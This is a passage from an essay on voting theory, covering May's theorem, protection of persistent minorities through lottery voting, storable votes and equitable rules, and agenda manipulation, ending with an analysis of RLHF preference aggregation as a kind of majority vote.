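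He replies that people take part in politics by proposing things as well as by voting, so a rule that makes some proposals harder to pass disadvantages the people who would make them. The axiom therefore removes one complaint a minority might have, that its proposals need more votes than its opponents' do. The Saturday-keepers can't make this complaint under majority rule, and because of anonymity they can't complain that their ballots count for less either.

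Neither neutrality nor anonymity prevents the same people from losing every time. If every voter in the town's first vote reversed their ballot, 60 people would vote for Saturday closing and 40 for Sunday. Saturday would win, as the neutrality axiom requires, and the same 60 people would be on the winning side. This is true of every rule that satisfies the axiom, because when all the votes and the result reverse together, everyone who agreed with the old result agrees with the new one. Anonymity doesn't help, because 40 people still lose however the voters exchange their ballots.

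The two conditions also apply only once there is something to vote on. Christiano observes that some groups may have little influence because they can rarely put an issue on the agenda, and others because they lack information about what people want or the ability to build coalitions. He concludes that equal votes are not enough for political equality. If the council never puts "each shop chooses" on the ballot, the Saturday-keepers cannot vote for it, even though their votes count equally.

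An equal procedure can partly answer the complaint about inferior standing, since it doesn't insult anyone by giving others extra votes. But in *The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano argues that a persistent minority can see that society keeps setting back its fundamental interests, which amounts to publicly treating its members as inferiors. He thinks this weakens democracy's authority over them, and that institutions should be designed to prevent persistent minorities. The argument doesn't depend on backtracking or on any individual having less power, so it gives the Saturday-keepers a better complaint than the power of numbers does.

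A federal arrangement is one possible response. If most of the Saturday-keepers live in one neighborhood, that neighborhood could choose its own closing day. The rule for the town as a whole would then violate anonymity, as voting by districts does. Any Sunday-keepers in that neighborhood could also become a persistent minority.

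## Can another even-handed procedure give minorities more?

Federalism helps the Saturday-keepers only if they live near one another. The town could instead change its town-wide voting procedure without giving anyone extra ballots or favoring either option.

May's theorem doesn't rule out every even-handed alternative to majority rule, because it covers only rules that give the same result whenever the same profile comes up. If the same 60 people always vote against the same 40, any such rule that satisfies the neutrality axiom must either let one group win every time or declare a tie every time. The groups can share the victories only if the procedure involves chance or links one decision to another, and May's framework includes neither.

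### Drawing one ballot

In *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, Saunders (2010) makes a case for lottery voting. Everyone votes as usual, then an official draws one ballot at random, and that ballot decides the result. Each voter has the same chance of casting the deciding ballot, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote.

Saunders adapts an example from the political theorist Peter Jones. Three quarters of a society are economizers, who always want the cheaper option. The other quarter are aesthetes, who would pay more for beauty and a clean environment. The society faces four decisions on matters such as tree planting, street cleaning and pollution.

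| Procedure | Expected wins, economizers to aesthetes | Chance that the aesthetes win at least once | People who get their way on an average decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 4–0 | 0% | 75% |
| Coin toss | 2–2 | 94% | 50% |
| Lottery voting | 3–1 | 68% | 62.5% |

Under lottery voting, the aesthetes lose any one decision with probability 3/4 and all four with probability (3/4)⁴, or about 32 per cent, so they have about a 68 per cent chance of winning at least one. The last column falls to 62.5 per cent because three quarters of the people now win 75 per cent of the time and the other quarter win 25 per cent of the time.

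Saunders thinks that 4–0 is unfair to the aesthetes, but that 2–2 would be unfair to the economizers, who are three times as numerous. Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about rescues. John Taurek would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five others. T. M. Scanlon objects that the extra people in the larger group could reject a procedure that gives their presence no weight, and he would save the five. A weighted lottery gives the extra people some weight without guaranteeing that their group wins. Saunders finds such a lottery more reasonable in politics than in rescues, because in politics perhaps neither option is worse from an impartial point of view, and voters want a say in the decision as well as a result they like.

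Saunders accepts that fewer people get their way on average. Suppose eight people split into the same groups of five and three on each of eight decisions. Majority rule gives each of the five 8 wins and the others none, for a total of 40. Proportional shares would give each of the five 5 wins and each of the three 3, for a total of 34. Saunders still prefers proportional shares because everyone then has some part in governing the group.

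### How even-handed is a lottery?

Lottery voting doesn't meet May's conditions as he wrote them, because they assume that each set of ballots determines one result. Saunders argues that it keeps what is attractive about those conditions, and restating them in terms of chances supports him. If voters swap ballots with each other, neither option's chance of winning changes. Reversing every ballot swaps the options' chances, so if x led y 60–40, x would now have a 40 per cent chance and y a 60 per cent chance. Each extra vote for an option also raises its chance.

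Of May's conditions, positive responsiveness changes most when adapted to lotteries. May requires that one vote turn a tie into a win, but in a lottery among 100 voters, one voter's switch at 50–50 raises the favoured option's chance only to 51 per cent. Majority rule, however, fails the lottery's version of the condition, which requires every added vote to raise an option's chance, because a sixty-first vote makes no difference to an option that already has 60.

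Ackerman's concession that a suitable lottery is as neutral as majority rule therefore seems right. But the restated conditions don't single out lottery voting either. The society could draw three ballots and follow their majority. In a large society, the aesthetes would then win about 16 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. The more ballots the society draws, the closer the procedure comes to majority rule, and every version treats all voters alike and all options alike. So even-handedness doesn't determine how often a minority should win. The case for drawing a single ballot depends on Saunders's further claim that chances should be proportional to numbers.

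Lottery voting also does not favour laws that respect liberal neutrality. When the town chooses between Sunday closing and free choice, free choice has a 40 per cent chance of winning. When the town chooses between Sunday and Saturday closing, a law closing every shop on Saturday has the same chance. The Saturday-keepers win more often than under majority rule, but the procedure treats a law that accommodates both groups the same as one that imposes the minority's day on everybody.

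### Extremists, patchworks and second tries

A procedure that gives every minority a chance of getting its way also gives one to racists and fanatics. Saunders replies that their policies are objectionable because they are unjust, and would be just as objectionable with majority support. Courts could strike them down under either procedure. This is a fair reply, but it leaves judges to protect rights, which again raises the question of who decides which options are unjust.

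He also suggests a minimum level of support, such as 10 per cent, below which an option has no chance of winning. With two options, this still treats both alike, but a harmless minority of 8 per cent would again lose every time. Finally, he replies that some people vote for extremists as a protest because they don't expect them to win, and might vote more responsibly if any ballot could decide the result.

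Groups may also refuse to compromise if they have some chance of getting everything they want. Saunders hopes that the risk of losing will make people think about the losers' position, and he suggests public voting so that others can hold voters to account for unreasonable demands. Public voting could harm an unpopular minority, whose members may have good reason to keep their votes secret.

However, lottery voting gives both sides more reason to persuade people. Under majority rule, a group with a safe lead can ignore everyone else, and a group that grows from 10 to 20 per cent of the voters still loses. In a lottery, that growth would double the smaller group's chance of winning.

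Another objection is that different groups will win different votes and leave an inconsistent set of policies. Saunders points out that majority rule can also produce inconsistent policies. Suppose a government can afford any two of three measures, but not all three: lower taxes, more spending on education and more on defence. A different majority may support each one, so all three pass. Under either system, voters can decide closely connected questions together, or learn the result of one vote before they cast the next.

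Repeated votes are a more serious difficulty for the lottery. If the aesthetes could put the same proposal to four votes, they would have a 68 per cent chance of winning at least once. The economizers could then try to reverse the decision, with a 75 per cent chance of success each time. Saunders would protect each decision for a period that voters set in a separate vote held at the same time. Since nobody knows yet who will win, everyone has a reason to choose a period they could tolerate if they lost.

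The procedure also doesn't guarantee the aesthetes a win, since they still lose all four decisions about a third of the time. Taking turns would be more certain, but Saunders thinks it impractical because groups change and each would try to have its turn when something important came up. He doesn't recommend lottery voting for general use, and he thinks majority rule may well be better where majorities shift from issue to issue. The lottery suits cases where a persistent minority would otherwise have no influence, the groups' interests conflict and no option is terrible.

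### Equal roles for voters

The town could instead keep its rule deterministic and relax anonymity. In *Equitable Voting Rules*, Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule equitable if all voters have the same role. More exactly, for any two voters, some rearrangement of the whole electorate must put one in the other's place without ever changing a result. A committee whose chair decides alone fails this test, because putting anyone else in the chair's place would change some results.

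Voting by districts of equal size passes the test, because two voters from different districts can trade places without changing the result if their whole districts trade places too. This procedure can let four voters out of nine defeat the other five.

Much smaller groups can win under other equitable rules. For example, the town's 100 people could sit in ten rows of ten. If everyone in some row and everyone in some column votes for the same option, that option wins, and otherwise the majority decides. Only one side can do this, because every row crosses every column. A row and a column together contain 19 people, so 19 can defeat 81. The rule still satisfies the neutrality axiom and positive responsiveness.

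Bartholdi and colleagues prove that, for any number of voters n, some rule of this kind lets a group of about 2√n win, about twice their lower limit of √n. They explain the limit using voters in a circle and a rule that gives the same results if everyone moves round by the same number of places. If a group can impose its choice under this rule, so can the group k places round from it, for any k. The two groups must share a member, or they could impose opposite results. So the original group must contain two people exactly k places apart, for every k from 1 to n − 1. A group of s people has s² ordered pairs, counting each person paired with themselves for k = 0, and these must cover all n distances, so s² is at least n.

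None of this directs power to the people who keep losing. If the 40 Saturday-keepers take their seats at random, their chance of filling a whole row and a whole column is about one in ten million. If they did, they would win every vote for as long as they kept those seats and agreed with one another, and the other 60 would become the permanent losers. The roles are equal before people take their seats, but the rule does not depend on who will vote together afterwards.

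Equal roles also come much closer to anonymity when the requirement covers groups of voters as well as individuals. Two voters who share a district, for example, have a different joint role from two who don't. Bartholdi and colleagues show that if every pair must have the same joint role, and the rule also satisfies the neutrality axiom and positive responsiveness, then majority rule is the only possible rule for almost every size of electorate. If every group of six must have the same joint role, this is true for every size. May's theorem therefore holds under a much weaker condition than full anonymity.

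Anonymity may also make a rule harder to manipulate. *Sequential unanimity voting rules for binary social choice* (2024) describes work by Kivinen on rules that meet a slightly different standard of equity. Among those rules, anonymity is equivalent to several forms of resistance to group manipulation.

### Which majority should rule?

Real democracies use districts, so the majority of voters and the winners of most districts can disagree. Wodak (2024), in *Which Majority Should Rule?*, argues that if the majority should rule, it should be the popular majority, meaning the side with more votes overall. He gives examples with five districts and two options, Blue and Red. The first two rows of this table come from the same 55 voters, after a Red voter in district B and a Blue voter in district C change places:

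| Blue–Red votes | A | B | C | D | E | Districts won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original districts | 11–0 | 10–1 | 6–5 | 5–6 | 5–6 | Blue 3, Red 2 |
| Two voters change places | 11–0 | 11–0 | 5–6 | 5–6 | 5–6 | Blue 2, Red 3 |
| Twenty more Red voters | 11–10 | 11–10 | 5–6 | 5–6 | 5–6 | Blue 2, Red 3 |

Blue has 37 votes to Red's 18 in both of the first two rows, but Red wins most districts in the second. Wodak considers this arbitrary. The usual arguments for majority rule appeal to May's conditions, the number of satisfied people or the chance of reaching a correct answer. All of these concern how many people support an option, not where they live. He adds that a country may have several levels of districts. In the United States in 2012, Barack Obama won the presidency although Mitt Romney won most congressional districts. Anyone who wants the outcome to depend on districts therefore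 has to explain which level should count.

In the last row, the districts differ in size. If every district counts equally, Red wins, but a vote in a small district is then worth more than one in a large district. If each district counts in proportion to its population, Blue wins, because districts A and B have 42 of the 75 voters. Red would then have lost by gaining supporters, since it won with 18 of 55 votes and would lose with 38 of 75.

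Wodak argues convincingly that winning most districts is not just another kind of majority rule. His argument also counts against relying on districts to help minorities, since they help whichever minority happens to live in the right places. But he leaves open whether the majority should always rule, and he allows that federalism might justify limits on it. Saunders could therefore accept the whole argument and still prefer a lottery for the economizers and aesthetes.

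### Saving votes for what matters most

A lottery might let the aesthetes win on street cleaning, which they hardly care about, and lose on a park they love. Under storable votes, each voter receives the same number of votes to spread over several decisions, so the aesthetes could choose where to concentrate their influence.

Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, start with 100 citizens and three proposals. A group of 55 wants all three to pass, and the other 45 want none to. Each member of the majority values winning on the three proposals at 3, 2 and 1 respectively, and each member of the minority values it at 1, 2 and 3. Majority rule passes all three, for a total value of 330. If the minority won only on the last proposal, the total would be 410. Vote trading won't produce this result, because the 55, like the town's 60, have nothing to gain from trading.

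A smaller case shows how storing votes can change the result. Three people oppose two proposals that another two support. Everyone must cast one regular vote on each proposal and also has two bonus votes to use on either. Suppose that each group shares its priorities, doesn't yet know how much the later proposal will matter to it, and is equally likely to care a little or a lot about the first. In equilibrium, meaning that neither group could do better by changing its strategy alone, the minority casts 2 votes on the first proposal if it cares little and 6 if it cares a lot. The majority casts 5 or 7. Each group uses the rest on the second proposal. The table gives the minority's votes first:

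| | Majority cares little about the first proposal | Majority cares a lot about it |
|---|---|---|
| Minority cares little about it | 2–5, then 6–7: minority loses both | 2–7, then 6–5: minority wins the second |
| Minority cares a lot about it | 6–5, then 2–7: minority wins the first | 6–7, then 2–5: minority loses both |

The minority wins two of these eight votes. It wins the first proposal only when it cares a lot and the majority doesn't, so the total value in this example is slightly higher than under majority rule.

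Storable votes involve no chance (except to break ties), and they treat all voters alike and all options alike. They can give a different result from majority rule because voters choose how much weight their ballots carry, whereas May's ballots record only 1, 0 or −1. In the 6–5 result, two people outvoted three.

With two proposals and two bonus votes per voter, however, a minority whose members share the same priorities can win only if it is at least two thirds as large as the majority. Out of 100 people, 25 aesthetes could cast at most 75 votes on one proposal, while the 75 economizers could cast 150 on both. More decisions and bonus votes would help the minority. With four decisions and 12 bonus votes per voter, the aesthetes could cast 325 votes on one decision, while the economizers could cast only 300 on each if they spread theirs evenly.

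The aesthetes would have to coordinate to do this. If everyone spreads their votes evenly, the result is the same as under majority rule, and one aesthete changing strategy alone will usually make no difference. Casella and colleagues prove that with only two proposals, such an equilibrium always exists, so the minority could stay stuck in it.

In the experiments, students at three American universities voted on pairs of proposals, mostly in committees of three against two, for payments that depended on how much each proposal was worth to them. The theory predicted that the minority would win 19 per cent of the time when members of a group had different priorities, and 25 per cent when they shared priorities. The frequency of minority victories and the payoffs matched the theory. Participants didn't always use the number of votes that the theory recommended, but they consistently cast more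 on proposals that were worth more to them. The procedure reduced the majority's advantage, but minority members still earned less, about $17 on average compared with about $31 for majority members.

A laboratory committee of five can coordinate much more easily than a town. In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) used field data to estimate the effect of a single bonus vote in larger elections. When the minority's preferences were particularly intense, it had a 15 to 30 per cent chance of winning at least one contest. When it did win, there was an 85 to 95 per cent chance that total welfare rose. The benefits were smaller and less certain when both sides cared equally.

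How well the Saturday-keepers did would depend largely on the agenda. If the 60 could keep proposing new Sunday laws, the 40 would have to use their votes to defend themselves. The 40 could also save enough votes to make every shop close on Saturday. If they used their votes to win free choice, they would give up influence over roads and schools. That trade is reasonable when the issue is a park, but if choosing one's own day of rest is a right, the Saturday-keepers shouldn't have to give up influence on other issues to secure it.

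## What becomes of the neutrality axiom with more than two options?

The town has voted on its closing laws two at a time, but it has three to choose from: everyone closes on Sunday, everyone closes on Saturday, or each shop chooses. May's condition needs rewording for three options, because it is unclear what reversing a result would then mean. Social choice theorists usually generalize the idea that the options' names should not matter. If we rename the options on every ballot, for example by swapping "Sunday" and "Saturday", the winner must be renamed in the same way. In symbols, f(σP) = σf(P) for every profile of rankings P and every renaming σ.

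This many-option axiom applies only when the options change names on all the ballots, so it is weaker than the extended version Sen describes, which requires a rule to treat every pair of options alike.

### The same ballots, different winners

Suppose a committee of nine ranks the three laws:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sunday closing | Each shop chooses | Saturday closing |
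| 3 | Saturday closing | Each shop chooses | Sunday closing |
| 2 | Each shop chooses | Saturday closing | Sunday closing |

Under plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins, so the committee adopts Sunday closing, which has four votes to the other options' three and two. The Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second. Free choice wins with 11 points to 8 for each of the other two laws. Free choice also wins under pairwise majority, which elects the option that beats every other one head to head, called the Condorcet winner. It beats Sunday closing by 5 to 4 and Saturday closing by 6 to 3.

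All three rules satisfy the axiom, since none uses the options' names. Yet one selects a law that favours the Sunday-keepers, and the other two select the law that accommodates everyone. "Each shop chooses" wins under those two because no member ranks it last. If it traded places with "Sunday closing" on every ballot, the same two rules would elect "Sunday closing".

If all nine members in the example reverse their rankings, Sunday closing gets five first places and wins again under plurality rule. The wording of the axiom therefore matters with three options, because a rule can pass the renaming test and still choose the same law from opposite sets of ballots, which is impossible with two.

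Borda and pairwise majority can disagree too. In *The Logic Behind Voting*, Pacuit gives an example in which 21 voters rank four candidates, and plurality, Borda and pairwise majority each elect a different one.

### Majorities in a circle

Pairwise majority sometimes has no winner at all. Suppose three people vote:

- Voter 1 ranks Sunday closing first, then free choice, then Saturday closing.
- Voter 2 ranks free choice first, then Saturday closing, then Sunday closing.
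- Voter 3 wants the whole town to rest together, and ranks Saturday closing first, then Sunday closing, then free choice.

Sunday closing beats free choice, free choice beats Saturday closing, and Saturday closing beats Sunday closing, each by two votes to one. Whichever law the three voters adopt, two of them would prefer the same alternative.

No rule that satisfies anonymity and the neutrality axiom can select a single winner here. Suppose such a rule selects Sunday closing. Rename the options on every ballot, so that Sunday closing becomes free choice, free choice becomes Saturday closing, and Saturday closing becomes Sunday closing. By the neutrality axiom, free choice must now win. But the renamed ballots are the same three ballots cast by different voters, so by anonymity Sunday closing must still win. The same argument excludes the other two laws, and the result has to be a three-way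 tie.

Whether such ties are unavoidable depends on the number of voters. *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule* (Horan, Osborne and Sanver, 2019) cites the economist Hervé Moulin's result that the two conditions force ties whenever the number of options is a divisor of the number of voters other than 1, or a sum of such divisors. With 100 voters, they force ties for two or four options, but not for three. The town could therefore always choose one of its three laws, but sometimes it would have to choose one that everyone ranks last. If 50 people rank A, B, C and the other 50 rank B, A, C, the two conditions rule out A and B as single winners, leaving only C.

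Committees often avoid the question by voting on two options and then matching the winner against the third. The three voters in the circle would get these results:

| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday closing beats free choice | Saturday closing beats Sunday closing | Saturday closing |
| Free choice beats Saturday closing | Sunday closing beats free choice | Sunday closing |
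| Saturday closing beats Sunday closing | Free choice beats Saturday closing | Free choice |

The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the law. Although each vote satisfies May's two-option axiom, the procedure as a whole, with a fixed order, violates the many-option axiom because an option's place in the order depends on its name.

A bad voting order can do worse than pick one side's favourite. Fishburn (1974), in *Paradoxes of voting*, studied cases in which successive majority votes elect an option that every voter ranks below some other one. This can happen here if we add a second Saturday law that also makes every shop fill in a weekly form, and all three voters rank it just below the plain Saturday law. Free choice beats the plain Saturday law, then loses to Sunday closing, which loses to the law with the form. The law with the form wins, although all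 three voters prefer the plain Saturday law.

Cycles are apparently very rare in elections to public office. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, knows of only two cases without a Condorcet winner among more than 300 American elections with ranked ballots. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, note that cycles cannot occur if all voters rank the candidates by how close they are to the voter's own position on a single left–right line. The committee of nine meets this condition, with free choice as the middle option, whereas Voter 3 violates it by ranking the middle option last. Votes on dividing money are prone to cycles because the losers can always offer part of the majority a better deal, as with the budget of 90. The rarity of cycles in candidate elections is therefore weak evidence about votes on who gets what.

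### Voting on packages

The order of votes matters even without a cycle if someone can decide which questions go together. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that a majority of voters can lose on a majority of issues. Plus Magazine illustrates this with five people and three issues:

| Voter | House | Garden | TV | Issues lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
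| Bob | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Carla | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Each of the other two | No | No | No | 0 |
| Result | No, 3–2 | No, 3–2 | No, 3–2 | |

A different majority supports each result. *Complexities of Majority Voting* explains that any two majorities of the same voters must overlap, though often no majority agrees on everything. Here only two people belong to all three majorities.

Now suppose the five vote once, on "yes to everything" against "no to everything". If the issues matter equally to them, Ali, Bob and Carla each prefer "yes to everything", because it matches their views on two of the three issues. It passes by 3 to 2, although each part of it would fail by the same margin in a separate vote. Both ways of voting satisfy the neutrality axiom, but they give opposite results on every issue.

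The passengers in the train compartment combine the smoking and radio questions themselves, by trading votes. A town council can also combine issues for voters by putting them in one proposal. Suppose 55 townspeople oppose a Sunday law and 45 support it. If the council attaches the law to repairs that 20 of the opponents badly want, the package can pass by 65 to 35.

### What would single out one rule again?

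The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known theorem about three or more options in 1951. He proved that no rule can simultaneously rank the options consistently for every profile, respect unanimous preferences, avoid having a dictator, and rank any two options only by how people vote on those two. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) notes that pairwise majority meets all of his conditions except the one that forbids cycles. But Arrow's conditions differ from May's, and his theorem doesn't establish which rules satisfy May's.

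Horan and colleagues observe that with more than two options, many rules satisfy May's conditions. If voters rank the options without ties, every rule that awards points by place, with more points for each higher place, satisfies anonymity, the many-option neutrality axiom and a version of positive responsiveness. To recover a unique rule, theorists have had to restrict the ballots or add conditions, and different choices lead to different rules.

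*A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List 2004) shows that if each voter may name only one option or abstain, May's conditions single out plurality rule. The proof resembles the one for two options. By anonymity, only the totals matter. Suppose the committee chose Saturday closing with three votes although Sunday closing had four. If we exchange the two names, neutrality requires that Sunday closing win with three votes against four. But we get the same totals if one voter switches from Sunday to Saturday on the original ballots, and positive responsiveness then makes Saturday closing the only winner, which is a contradiction.

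Goodin and List claim that plurality is the right way to count single-name ballots if a society uses them, as Britain, Canada and the United States do in legislative elections, but they don't defend using such ballots. When voters may instead approve as many options as they like, a similar theorem, with a stronger form of anonymity, selects approval voting, under which the option with the most approvals wins. The argument for plurality is therefore only as strong as the case for asking voters to name just one option. Single-name ballots can't reveal a cycle, or record that five members of the committee of nine rank Sunday closing last.

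Horan and colleagues keep full rankings and add Nash independence, which requires that removing losing options leave the result unchanged. When a Condorcet winner exists and no voter is indifferent between options, the rule must then elect it. Without a Condorcet winner, the rule must declare a tie, because any sole winner would tie or lose to some rival head to head. That would violate Nash independence, since May's theorem gives the rival at least a tie once only the two of them remain. But positive responsiveness makes ties easy to break. With three voters, three options and no indifference, a rule can still satisfy all the conditions by calling the cycle a tie. With a fourth voter or a fourth option, no rule can, even if we add to the profiles with a Condorcet winner only those in which one voter's change of mind would produce one.

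Dasgupta and Maskin accept a similar limit. In their 2020 paper, they add to their earlier conditions the requirement that voters can never gain by misreporting their preferences. If some rule can meet all these conditions for a given range of preferences, pairwise majority is the only rule that does.

A society may still need to choose an option when there is a cycle. For three options, Holliday and Pacuit add two main conditions to May's. Adding a voter who ranks the winner first must not make it lose. And if one option would win without a second and beats it head to head, adding the second must not make both lose. With two technical conditions about enlarging the electorate, the rule must choose among the winners under Minimax, which elects the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. If A beats B by ten votes, C beats A by eight and B beats C by six, Minimax elects C.

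This theorem still needs the neutrality axiom. Without it, a rule that always elects whichever option comes first on a fixed list, regardless of the ballots, would meet every other condition.

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) derives the Borda count by relaxing Arrow's requirement so that the result for two options may also depend on how many others each voter places between them. He then adds May's conditions and two more, one about combining groups of voters and one about small changes in their numbers. He justifies relaxing Arrow's requirement by arguing that a voter who puts z between x and y probably cares more about the difference between them than a voter who ranks them next to each other. This inference assumes that an outside observer has no information that distinguishes the options. It is reasonable for three unrelated proposals, but not when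 z is nearly a copy of x.

Recent papers have proposed further successors to May's theorem. Holliday's 2025 paper deals with elections that have four or five candidates, where methods that agree for three begin to give different results. His conditions select the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, breaking ties in favor of the one with the smallest defeat. Goto (2026) returns to plurality rule in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*. His main condition is that the result must not change when a copy of an option is added and every voter ranks the copy immediately below the original. Only plurality rule satisfies this condition together with anonymity, the neutrality axiom and a condition about merging electorates.

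The neutrality axiom appears in all of these theorems, so it gives no reason to choose one of the rules over another. The disagreement is over what ballots should record and which changes to the list of options should not affect the result.

### Who writes the list?

Goto's example of what goes wrong under Borda has five voters, two for x and three for y, the same proportions as in the town's vote between Saturday and Sunday closing. With two laws on the list, Sunday closing wins by 60 to 40. Suppose the town clerk, who keeps Saturday, adds a second Saturday law that differs only in requiring a notice on the door, and everyone ranks it just below the first. Under Borda, the original Saturday law now gets two points from each of 40 people and one from each of 60, for a total of 140. Sunday closing gets two points from each of 60 people, for a total of 120. Adding the near-copy has made the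 original Saturday law win, even though 60 of the 100 people oppose it.

Under plurality rule, the clerk would do better to divide the other side. Suppose 55 people now want free choice and 45 want Sunday closing. A clerk who favours Sunday closing can list "each shop chooses once a year" and "each shop chooses every week" as separate options. If the 55 divide 30 to 25, Sunday closing wins. Goto's condition doesn't prevent this, because it covers only copies that everyone ranks below the original. He also considers more realistic copies, which a fixed share of voters prefers to the original and the rest rank below it. He shows that with four or more options, the only point-scoring rule that never lets such a copy change the result among the original options is the one that always leaves them all tied.

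In both examples, the rule satisfies the many-option axiom before and after the clerk's addition. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) defines neutrality as not favouring any alternative "in the aggregation procedure itself", and the clerk has finished before aggregation begins. The axiom requires equal treatment of the options on the list. It doesn't require the list to treat conceptions of the good equally, so a clerk can give one religion three entries and another religion one, or none. (Near-duplicate answers in the data used to train an AI raise a similar problem.)

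Pairwise majority is much harder to manipulate by adding copies of an option. Sunday closing beats each version of Saturday closing by 60 to 40, however many versions the clerk adds. This is a good reason to prefer rules based on pairwise majority when the person who writes the list has a stake in the result.

But no rule can elect an option that isn't on the list. When the committee of nine chooses among all three laws by pairwise majority, free choice wins. If the clerk leaves free choice off the list, Saturday closing beats Sunday closing by 5 to 4, and the committee imposes one group's day of rest on everybody. Nash independence doesn't rule this out, since it applies only when losing options are removed.

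The town could let any resident add an option and then compare the options in pairs. That would take away most of the clerk's power, and it would help the Saturday-keepers when a majority supports free choice but someone has kept it off the ballot. It would not help them against 60 neighbours who rank Sunday closing first, because Sunday closing would then beat any law anyone could add.

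## Does training an AI on pooled preferences work like a majority vote?

Developers who train an AI on many people's preferences also need a list of options and a rule for counting. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow others. Given a question, or prompt, the model produces each possible answer with some probability. Developers then shift these probabilities towards answers that people like, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

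In RLHF, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from its starting probabilities. The people comparing answers are in effect voters, and the answers are the options, although each voter sees only a few.

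### From votes to probabilities

The standard formulas appear in a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, the same year as May's theorem. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), the model predicts that a person will prefer a with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))).

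Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap brings it closer to 0 or 1. Developers choose the scores that minimise the sum of log(1 + e^(r(loser) − r(winner))) over all comparisons. If 60 per cent of people prefer a to b, the sum is smallest when the predicted probability that a is preferred is also 0.6. The odds are then 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the gap between the scores is ln 1.5, about 0.41.

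In the last step, developers look for new probabilities π that maximize

(average score under π) − λ × KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities and λ for the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the new model gives. At the exact maximum, which real training only approximates, π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ). With two answers, the new odds of a are therefore its starting odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/λ).

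| Starting share of a | Penalty weight λ | Share of a if 60% prefer it | Share of a if 40% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 1 | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 86.5% | 0.2% |

The first row matches lottery voting, where an option with 60 per cent of the ballots has a 60 per cent chance of winning. This is because the reward model takes the logarithm of the vote odds, and the last step undoes the logarithm when the penalty weight is 1. A chatbot may answer the same prompt thousands of times, so the minority view gets a fairly steady 40 per cent of the answers, whereas a single town vote by lottery would give it a 40 per cent chance of getting everything and otherwise nothing.

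In the second row, the votes are the same, but the odds in favor of *a* are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. This is close to majority rule, under which *a* would always win. So whether the minority keeps its share depends on a setting that developers choose without input from voters.

### The starting model as a default

If the starting model gives *a* only 10 per cent of the time, the odds of *a* are 1 to 9. Training with a penalty weight of 1 raises them to 1.5 to 9, so the trained model gives *a* about 14 per cent of the time, even though most people prefer it.

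Reversing every vote shows that this breaks the neutrality axiom, restated for chances. Before the reversal, b has a share of 85.7 per cent. Neutrality requires a to have that share afterwards, but a gets 6.9 per cent. If a and b start out even, the reversal does swap their shares.

The starting model therefore works much like the default under a quota rule. With a penalty weight of 1, option a needs the support of 90 per cent of people to appear half the time, while option b needs only 10 per cent. Reducing the weight to 0.1 lowers the threshold for a to about 55 per cent, but it also almost eliminates the minority's share when the starting model gives both options equal probability. A developer who adjusts only this weight has to choose between a strong default and something close to winner-takes-all.

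May's neutrality axiom concerns what happens when only the votes are reversed. The formula never mentions the answers' names, and exchanging a and b in both the starting model and the votes would exchange the results, but that doesn't make it neutral in May's sense. A two-thirds quota has the same symmetry if the proposal and the status quo also change places, and it isn't neutral either.

This default has a practical purpose, since a reward model's scores are least reliable for answers unlike any that people compared. But unlike an old law, which a legislature once voted for, the starting probabilities come largely from patterns in text. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) complain in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that the penalty leaves a model's answers halfway between those people prefer and those of a pretrained model that nobody has shown to be aligned with people's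 preferences.

### Three answers and a Borda count

Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. The other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two.

Applying the formulas above to these five people, with an even start and equally many comparisons of each pair, gives the following shares:

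| Colours on the list | Penalty weight | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and red | 1 | 60% | 40% | |
| Blue and red | 0.1 | 98% | 2% | |
| All three | 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| All three | 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Green is nobody's favourite, and adding it doesn't change anyone's view of blue and red. Yet it changes the result from near-certain blue to near-certain red. The match with lottery voting also disappears, because drawing a ballot at random would still give blue 60 per cent of the time.

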